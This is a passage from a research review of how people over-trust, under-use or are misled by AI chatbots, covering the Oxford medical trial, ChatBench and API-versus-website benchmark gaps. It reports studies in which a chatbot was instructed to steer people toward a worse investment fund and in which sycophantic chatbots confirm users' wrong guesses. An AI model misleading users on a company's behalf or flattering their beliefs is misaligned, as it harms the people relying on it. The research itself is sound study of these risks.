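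These rates are closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure, because an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake is not trying to win an argument. They are more relevant where a company gives a chatbot a reason to mislead. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds tracking the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank stood to gain from their choice made no difference.

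In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same task. Across all five conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people to accept its assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. Of the people who had talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly judged that it was an AI, so mistaking a chatbot for a human cannot be the main reason for over-trust here. GPT-5's conversational manner might still have influenced people who knew it was an AI.

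People's opinions of an adviser poorly predict whether they will follow it. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet followed both equally. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, and their donations did not vary with the kind of advice they had received. A donation depends on values as well as facts, which may make it harder to shift than an answer about physics. Researchers who want to explain over-trust therefore need to record preference and behaviour separately. Musso and Kappes (2023) measured both in two paid investment games with 138 and 578 people,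 asking which kind of adviser people preferred and analysing how far they used the AI or human advice they received.

### Why a wrong answer convinces

A reader who cannot judge an answer directly has to judge it by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to each possible answer. The participants saw only the answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

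When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were correct. The models' own probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did. For instance, a model might assign its answer a 60% chance of being right, but explain it in three confident paragraphs that omit this uncertainty and leave the reader 85% sure. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

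Longer explanations made people more confident in the chatbot's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is the most direct evidence that fluency itself produces over-trust.

Jones and colleagues also found that wrong advice persuaded more people when it came in a conversation. In their third experiment, some people had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line message saying which answer was supposedly correct. On the last question, the assistant gave a wrong answer to both groups and persuaded 42% of people in conversation and 17% with the one-line message. This comparison is weaker evidence about fluency than the one by Steyvers and colleagues, because a conversation also contains arguments and replies to objections.

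In the earlier conversations without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it defended a true answer, and 48% when it defended a false one. The bare message was no more persuasive when true than when false. Explanations can therefore help people distinguish true answers from false ones, while making both more believable. Removing explanations would reduce belief in errors, but people would also reject more good advice.

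Some experiments find that AI advice makes people more confident, but *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports one in which confidence fell. In it, 440 people assessed their own judgements after receiving a conflicting recommendation presented as coming from AI. Confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice.

People's prior beliefs may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues measured confidence before and after each conversation. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76% on questions where people started out unsure, and fell from 95% to 81% on questions where they started out confident. A chatbot may make people more confident when they have no firm view and less confident when they have one. If so, the risk of false confidence is greatest on the questions where people most need help.

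### Misleading people with true examples

A chatbot can also lead people to a false conclusion without telling them anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone began with 2-4-6, proposed a rule, and received further examples from GPT-5.1 over three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as even numbers rising by two.

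Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. The example obeys the true rule, which allows any three even numbers, but the chatbot chose it to fit the guess. If the numbers can go up to 20, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, and only eight of them rise by two. A person who thinks the chatbot picked its example at random from all the sequences the rule allows should give 8-10-12 a 1 in 8 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. Their odds in favour of the narrow rule should therefore rise 125-fold. Their reasoning is correct, but their assumption about how the chatbot chose the example is false.

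Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let *h* be a possible rule, *d*₀ the first example, and *h*\* the rule that the user proposes after seeing it. An unbiased source draws the next example from the true rule, so over many rounds a careful reasoner moves towards the truth. A sycophantic source draws it from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the examples one would expect if the user's guess were right. If users propose rules in proportion to how likely they think them, then averaged over all users and all the examples they might see:

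average belief in *h* after the new example = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

People become surer of the rule they had already guessed, whether it is right or wrong, so the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth. This can happen even if none of them is biased or wants flattery.

In the experiment, the researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

| Chatbot's instructions | People who found the rule |
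|---|---|
| Pick examples at random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Pick examples that contradict the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Validate the user's thinking | 11.8% |
| Pick examples that fit the user's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was set up to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. Random examples had a large and clear advantage over the ordinary chatbot, though more people dropped out before the end when the examples were random, which may slightly exaggerate that advantage. The researchers' planned comparison between confirming and contradicting examples (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant.

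A user who checked every example would have found nothing wrong with the ones that confirmed the guess. To catch this kind of error, the user has to ask for an example that might prove the guess wrong, which is harder than looking up a fact.

### How often people say they check

Few people admit to acting on a chatbot's advice without checking it. FinTech Global's *1 in 5 investors refuse to trust AI with money* (2025) reports that only 5% of people in an InvestorsObserver survey act on AI recommendations without human checks. The survey covered more than 1,000 US internet users aged 35 to 60, but 64% had never used a chatbot for investment advice. If the 5% is a share of all respondents, and everyone in that 5% had used a chatbot for this purpose, they would make up about 14% of those who had.

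Even 14% is far below the rates at which people follow wrong answers in experiments. People may exaggerate how careful they are, and they probably take more care with their savings than with a puzzle. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, too, more than half of the people who had the optional verification button did not use it.

The experiments also made checking harder. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted using it. Their results show how often people catch an error just by thinking about it. People who can search the web or ask a friend would probably catch more.

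### From follow rates to the evaluation gap

All the follow rates above are conditional on the answer being wrong. To estimate how often people accept a wrong answer in practice, one also has to know how often the chatbot gives one:

accepted errors = chatbot's error rate × share of wrong answers that people follow

If users accept 73.2% of wrong answers, which is Shaw and Nave's pooled rate, they would accept an error in 36.6% of consultations with a chatbot that is wrong half the time, but in only 3.7% with one that is wrong 5% of the time.

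People also reject right answers. The first experiment measured how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. At those rates, the balance between the two mistakes depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

| Chatbot's error rate | Consultations in which people follow a wrong answer | Consultations in which people reject a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39.9% | 3.7% |
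| 5% | 4.0% | 6.9% |

If people behaved the same way with a more accurate chatbot, under-use would cause more wrong decisions than over-trust once the error rate fell below about 8%. Over-trust looks like the larger problem in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, partly because participants see so many wrong answers they could trust.

The calculation also limits how much of the evaluation gap over-trust can explain. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time in use, catching and correcting every error would raise users' accuracy by only five percentage points. A much larger gap points to other causes, such as incomplete questions or under-use.

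Current error rates vary widely with the question and the model. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the factual questions that a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

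These rates exclude the questions a model gets right, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two models each know the answers to 80% of a user's questions. If one guesses on 59% of the rest, 11.8% of its replies will be wrong, and at the pooled follow rate people will accept an error in 8.6% of consultations. If the other guesses on 4% of the rest, people will accept an error in 0.6%. Real models differ in how much they know, so the comparison is only illustrative. Still, a fifteenfold difference is much larger than the effect pay and feedback had on users in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

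### Whether it is unreasonable to follow

Someone who follows a source that is usually right will sometimes repeat its errors, and this does not make them foolish. Shaw and Nave agree that what they call cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot did slightly better overall than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. If people's behaviour stayed the same, access would have lowered their accuracy only if the chatbot had been wrong more than about 64% of the time. With pay and feedback, when people did better on their own, this threshold falls to about 47%.

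Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design meets this objection, because deferring to a chatbot that is almost always wrong cannot be sensible delegation. But the participants did not know this, and whether it was reasonable to follow the chatbot depends on what they had grounds to expect. Many people's experience of chatbots is good, and when the researchers put the same questions to leading models, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest one. The experiments therefore show that following the chatbot did harm, but not that it was unreasonable.

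A better reply is that people consulted the chatbot less, and got more answers right, when they were paid for accuracy. If they had really thought that the chatbot knew more than they did, the reward would have given them no reason to consult it less. This suggests that some of them had doubts that they ignored when there was no reward. A defender of the participants could answer that ignoring such doubts is also reasonable when nothing depends on the answer. If so, experiments without rewards overstate how readily people follow a chatbot when the outcome matters to them. However, in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received pay and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

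The trust that participants showed in the study by Jones and colleagues is harder to excuse, at least among those who received feedback. They had just learned that the assistant had been wrong all four times, and 21% still let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Participants who received no feedback were also mistaken to trust the assistant, but they had little evidence that it was unreliable.

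A person can sensibly accept an answer as the best available and still be unsure of it, and someone who is unsure is more likely to check before doing anything irreversible. In experiment 2 by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with the chatbot and no money at stake rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 but got 10% of the answers right. Past good answers from chatbots could justify some of that confidence, but not necessarily for a question about a minor detail in an obscure film. The researchers note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

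## Randomised studies of a model alone and of people using it

Researchers can measure the evaluation gap directly only by giving the same tasks to a model alone and to people using it. Two large studies have done this, one with medical decisions and the other with exam questions. The replies contained no planted errors, so both studies also show how often people get a right answer from an ordinary chatbot and then fail to use it.

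In a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year (cited in *CARE-Bench*, 2026). Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

### The Oxford medical trial

The Oxford trial tested this kind of decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario and to decide what to do. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

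Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts to mention. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

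The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before replying) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Their list counted as correct if it shared at least one condition with the doctors' list.

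The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions straight to the models.

| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversations with users | Right course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded in at most about 48% of cases. It was also better at naming the most dangerous conditions.

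No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in how often it chose the right course of action. Across all groups, about 43% of participants' choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

In the trial, the models' average score for naming conditions fell from 94.9% by at least 60 percentage points when people used them. Their average for choosing a course of action fell by at least 12 points, from 56.3% to less than 44.2%. The smaller drop arguably matters more to a patient, who can get the right treatment without knowing what is wrong as long as they go to the right place. The models alone were also much weaker at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions, so a patient who followed their advice perfectly would still often have gone to the wrong place.

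### Where the right condition was lost

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to split the larger gap into two losses. Averaged over the three models:

- model alone: 94.9% of answers included a relevant condition
- conversation with a user: 68.6% mentioned one, a loss of 26.3 points
- user's final answer: at most 34.5% included one, a further loss of at least 34.1 points

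In the formula for accuracy in use, *a* is 0.686. If everyone who answered correctly took their answer from the chatbot, *u*, the share of the chatbot's correct answers that people adopted, was at most 50%. The true share was probably lower, because some people will have recognised the condition themselves.

If people had always adopted a relevant condition when the chatbot mentioned one, 68.6% of final answers would have been right, a gain of 34 points. If instead the chatbots had mentioned one as often as they did when working alone, and people had still adopted it only half the time, about 48% would have been right, a gain of 13 points. Closing the remaining 13 points of the gap would require both changes.

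Over-trust cannot explain most of this gap. Someone who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been right about twice as often as the participants were. Trusting the chatbot could reduce accuracy mainly in the 31.4% of conversations that contained no relevant condition, where it might stop people from relying on their own knowledge or looking elsewhere. Even if all of those people would otherwise have done as well as the control group, over-trust would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points, a quarter of the gap.

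The second loss is under-use, where the right answer appeared in the conversation but people left it out. This does not necessarily mean they distrusted the chatbot. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

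Suppose a chatbot says a headache could be migraine or meningitis, and the user writes down only migraine when the correct answer is meningitis. The user has accepted a wrong suggestion and rejected a right one, and trusting the chatbot more would not have helped them choose. The scoring rule may also overstate the loss in practice, because the trial did not penalise people for listing every suggestion, but such a list would tell a real patient little.

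Other accounts of the trial give different causes. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to inaccurate and inconsistent information from the models. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Google, attributes the fall in accuracy largely to users who gave incomplete or misleading information. Both problems occurred, and two thirds of the models' suggestions were wrong. But more than half of the fall came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, so better descriptions from users would not have been enough to prevent the fall.

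### What people typed

To see why the conversations went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

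Missing information is therefore the most likely main cause of the first loss. Nine out of 30 conversations (30%) is also close to the 31.4% of all conversations in which no relevant condition came up, but the sample is too small for the match to be strong evidence.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

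Some failures combined an omission by the user with a mistake by the model. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room and told the other to lie down in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The person told to lie down had left out an important fact, but a doctor who heard the other symptoms would have asked about it.

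The transcripts contain only a little evidence of anthropomorphism. When asked to justify their choices, two users gave answers suggesting they had relied on the chatbot's human-like manner, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user seems to have withheld information on purpose and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. This is a mild form of deliberate probing, so users can also leave out symptoms because they distrust the chatbot.

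Two cases of one behaviour and one of the other, in a sample of 30, are too few to estimate how common either is. People may also be swayed by a confident tone without noticing it or writing it down. Still, incomplete messages were far more common in the sample than either behaviour. Some people learned less than they could have because they asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Others recovered well, including one user who corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone) and then reached the right conclusion.

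In the survey after the trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions. They were about as confident in their own decisions as the control group, while people who had used Command R+ were less confident. But in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, access to a chatbot raised confidence considerably. One possible reason for the difference is that the medical chatbots often offered several explanations rather than a single answer.

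### Exam questions and simulated patients

Two cheaper tests would both have failed to predict the results with real users. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios, and compared each model's score on a topic with how well people using that model did on the matching scenario.

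The exam score was higher than the user score in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 for the course of action. In several cases, the exam score was above 80% while the user score was below 20%. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated. This is the more serious problem, because a developer could correct for exam scores that were always 40 points too high, but could not use these scores to identify the topics on which users would struggle.

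The second test replaced the participants with simulated users. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in all.

The simulated patients did much better than real users, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They also varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Where their accuracy on the course of action was 10 percentage points higher, real users' accuracy was only two or three points higher on average. Their accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to that of real users.

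These results come from one model following one set of instructions. A more realistic simulated user might predict more, and the second large study tried to build one from real conversations.

### ChatBench: the same gap with exam questions

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, covering mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement. Participants first answered three questions alone and then nine with the help of a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to try each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot. The published data, which include two pilot studies, contain 7,336 conversations.

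The researchers tested the models alone in two main ways. In the letter-only test, which several public leaderboards use, the model had to reply with a single letter from A to D. In the free-text test, it received the same question with no instructions on answer format, and a second model extracted its choice. The free-text test allows a model to work through a calculation before it answers, as it normally does in a chat.

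The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with people who could use it straight away.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone, letter only | GPT-4o alone, free text | People using GPT-4o | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 74% | 99% | 92% | 78% |
| High-school mathematics | 49% | 85% | 70% | 41% |
| College mathematics | 44% | 73% | 52% | 28% |
| Physics | 96% | 97% | 84% | 55% |
| Moral scenarios | 80% | 72% | 79% | 73% |

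When subjects are weighted by their number of questions, GPT-4o alone scored about 71% in the letter-only test and 87% in the free-text test, while people using it scored 78%. The evaluation gap, the model's score alone minus its users' score, is therefore minus 7 points for the letter-only test and plus 9 for the free-text test. Across both models and all subjects, letter-only scores differed from users' scores by an average of 21 points, and free-text scores by 10.

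Studies can reach opposite conclusions about whether people improve on the model, depending on whether they use its letter-only or free-text result as the baseline. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data and found that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They put the model's own accuracy at 71%, which matches the letter-only result, but the same people scored below the model's free-text result. In a dispute over ChatGPT Health, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the form of the test also affects how many failures testers find.

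Even the free-text test poorly predicted how accurately users would answer individual questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, so the model's accuracy explained only about a fifth of the variation in users' accuracy. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two had differed only by chance. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation to at most 0.63.

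The gap in accuracy between the two models also shrank when people used them. In the free-text test, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B. With users, its lead was 9 points when they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they tried the question first. A company that relied on the benchmark to choose between a large model and a cheap one would have overestimated the large model's advantage with users.

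### How users add and remove errors

GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank when people used the models because users did worse than GPT-4o alone on most questions but about as well as Llama alone. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model's free-text answers on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. For Llama, the figures were 39% and 44%.

Chang and colleagues studied how users ended up with wrong answers to questions that a model alone had answered correctly all 50 times. They used GPT-4o to classify the conversations in which this happened.

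| What the chatbot gave the user | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama-3.1-8B (116 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

Under-use explains the first row, and over-trust can explain at most the last. In most of these conversations, the user's first message did not closely restate the question. People often asked something related but different, or left out a number the model needed. The study's design may have made this more common, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting. They reasoned that people with their own questions usually have them in mind rather than on the screen.

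Under-use was a larger part of the problem in the Oxford trial, where a relevant condition came up in at least 52% of the conversations that ended in a wrong answer. The difference may arise because a user with a multiple-choice question can match the chatbot's answer to one of four options, while the Oxford participants had to choose among several conditions without knowing how many were right. In both studies, though, most failures were not cases of a user simply believing a wrong answer.

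Most people in ChatBench gained from using a chatbot. Those who tried each question before using the chatbot went on to correct 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer, and GPT-4o was usually much better than they were at the tasks.

Users sometimes corrected the model. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which users chose the right answer to questions the model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of these, the chatbot had given the right answer, which suggests that the user's messages had helped it. In the rest, the user found the right answer without getting it from the chatbot. The second pattern was especially common with Llama.

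But some of these corrections show only that people did not need the chatbot. On moral scenarios, Llama alone scored 49% in free text, and people using it scored 72% to 74%. Using Llama did not improve people's scores, since those who answered without a chatbot scored 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Riedl and Weidmann argue that people and chatbots can achieve more together than either can alone. After adjusting for question difficulty and each person's ability, they estimate that Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-4o raised it by 24. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone, which Riedl and Weidmann take as evidence that the gain did not come only from copying the model's answers. However, if they identified those questions from tests in which the model answered with only a letter, part of the gain may have come from letting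 the model write out its reasoning.

ChatBench's comparison with an older experiment helps in judging over-trust. In that experiment, 1,621 people received written AI recommendations with explanations but could not reply to them. Whenever the AI was wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The contrast with ChatBench suggests that a conversation gives users a chance to notice and correct errors, although the tasks and the AI systems also differed.

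Riedl and Weidmann also tested whether some people work better with a chatbot because they consider what information it has. Psychologists call the ability to think about what other people know theory of mind. The researchers had a language model score users' messages for signs of a similar ability with the chatbot, such as adapting a request to what it had or had not been given. People with higher scores did better with the chatbot, but no better alone, and they received better replies.

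This complicates the case against treating a chatbot as a person. A user who considers what the listener knows, as people do in conversation, will supply the missing fact. The students in Petrasch and Jucks's study wrongly assumed that the chatbot shared their knowledge. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and the scores come from the messages. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a clear message may get both a high score and a good reply even if its writer never thought about the chatbot's point of view.

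### A simulated user trained on real conversations

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Chang and colleagues tried to make simulated users more realistic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the participants' conversations about 237 of their questions, training it to write like the participants and choose the same answers. They then had it hold new conversations about the other 159 questions.

| Method | Correlation with real users of GPT-4o | Correlation with real users of Llama-3.1-8B |
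|---|---|---|
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before fine-tuning, the simulated user rarely made human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do, just as the simulated patients had in the Oxford trial. Training it on real conversations reduced both problems, but for Llama the result was only slightly better than the free-text test, which needs no simulated user. The training conversations also came from the same study as the test, so a developer wanting a simulated patient would probably have to collect conversations with patients first.

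### Newer models and other fields

Both studies used models from 2024 and paid participants. Bean and colleagues paid each person £2.25, and real illness might make people take more care. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of money by comparing two pilot groups, and found that a bonus of a few cents for right answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points. But the effect of such a small bonus is weak evidence of how people behave when their health is at stake.

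The written scenarios could bias the Oxford results in either direction. Someone in real pain can answer questions about the pain that the scenario does not cover, but may also be frightened or fail to notice an important symptom. The participants left out some important symptoms even though the scenarios included them all.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with newer models, so it is unknown whether that gap has narrowed. More medical knowledge could not do much to close it, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. To narrow it, newer models would have to get more information from users or make it clearer which suggestion matters most. Better medical judgement could directly help with choosing the course of action, which the models alone got right only 56.3% of the time.

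The largest later study covers only the first of the two losses. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda and colleagues had 13,917 people discuss their real symptoms with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini in the Fitbit app. They randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chatbot that let the user lead the conversation or to one of four versions that asked for more information. For 517 participants, doctors compared the AI's diagnoses with those the participants reported receiving from a health professional. In these cases, the four versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the ordinary chatbot.

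This supports the view that missing information causes much of the first loss. Doctors who read the same conversations gave less accurate diagnoses than the AI did, so experts also found the users' descriptions hard to diagnose from. But Breda and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if it was among the AI's top five guesses, and they did not measure which guess the user believed. A list of five is more likely to contain the right condition than a list of two, but it also gives the user more wrong conditions to choose from.

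Google offered another trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), to 5,960 US adults. It found that people felt better prepared for an appointment after using a chatbot designed for the purpose. The trial measured the quality of the conversations and how people felt about them, but not whether people made better decisions.

People with medical training seem to lose less of a model's accuracy when they use it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge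 a list of possible diagnoses, the two steps at which the Oxford participants failed. The two studies also used different cases and models, so training may not be the only reason for the better result.

In some other fields, people using a model do better than the model alone. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026), 112 people answered nine questions about a 406-page flight manual with the help of a chatbot that searched the manual and wrote replies using one of three Llama models of different sizes. With all three models, people answered more accurately than the same system did when it received each question once. They could rephrase a question that had failed, see the passages the chatbot had used, and read the manual themselves, so some of their advantage may come from reading rather than from the conversation. The result also suggests that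 a chatbot is much easier to use well when its source is on the same screen.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and their accuracy was often close to or above that of the models alone. The gap between models alone and people using them was larger when the work was physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of beginners in a real laboratory. Those with language models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, although they needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells successfully. So few people in either group completed the whole sequence that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because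 a video can show a beginner how to handle the equipment.

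## Tests repeated under conditions closer to real use

A study with real users differs from a benchmark in several ways at once. People word the questions themselves, the product adds hidden instructions, the conversation runs over several turns, and the researchers score the user's decision instead of the chatbot's reply. If the results are worse, any of these differences could be the reason. To measure the effect of each one, researchers can repeat a test with only that condition changed and see how much the score changes.

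### The same questions on the website and over the API

Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison, without any users, to get their average difference of 3.4 percentage points between the API and the chatbots. Between March and May 2026, they tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, using 858 questions from six general ones and smaller samples from tests of social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge. Companies can change a model without notice, so the team sent each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other. They did this five times, each time in a new chat and a clean browser with memory off. They also turned off web search in ChatGPT and Claude, and asked Gemini, which has no such switch, not to search.

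All seven systems scored lower on the website, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Some drops on single benchmarks were much larger. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 19 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more sycophantic on the website, losing 28.4 points on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is describing a dispute.

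The systems also ranked differently on the website than through the API. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, it was only 0.11. A buyer who sees a model lead an API ranking by a point or two therefore learns very little about how the chatbot performs on the website.

Wang and colleagues could not find the cause of the difference in accuracy between the website and the API. Adding published copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests made the answers about as inconsistent as the website's but left the difference in accuracy almost unchanged. Changing the randomness settings did not affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning affected it in only one of eight tests. Some hidden part of the product may be responsible, or the website may run a slightly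 different version of the model.

The websites were also simpler than the ones people use, because search and memory were off. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of search by putting 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant three times each. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge.

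| Benchmark | Web search | Correct over the API | Correct on the ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, the website was again a little less accurate than the API. Search lowered accuracy in every case, and on SafetyBench it lowered the API's accuracy so much that the website became the more accurate of the two.

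These small differences are not very stable. Wang and colleagues also gave BBQ questions to GPT-5.3 Instant, and it scored higher on the website (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%). The two teams used different samples of questions and different kinds of account. An average over many benchmarks is more reliable than the result on any one of them.

On SafetyBench without search, the API also replied with only the chosen option more often than the website did (39.1% of replies compared with 1.5%). Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make readers more confident, so people on the website may get slightly worse answers that seem more convincing.

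The product difference is much smaller than the gaps in the Oxford trial. It also cannot explain the nine points that people using GPT-4o lost in ChatBench, because that study ran its conversations through the API, as Encarnación and colleagues point out. In ordinary use, a product difference would probably add to a loss like that.

### Right once and right every time

The websites were less consistent as well as less accurate. When Wang and colleagues compared two attempts at the same question, both were right or both wrong 96.9% of the time over the API and 94.8% on the website. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show this variation between attempts.

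*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed at Google to expose it. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions cover 136 tasks, each in four slightly different versions. The team gave each of 18 models every question six times.

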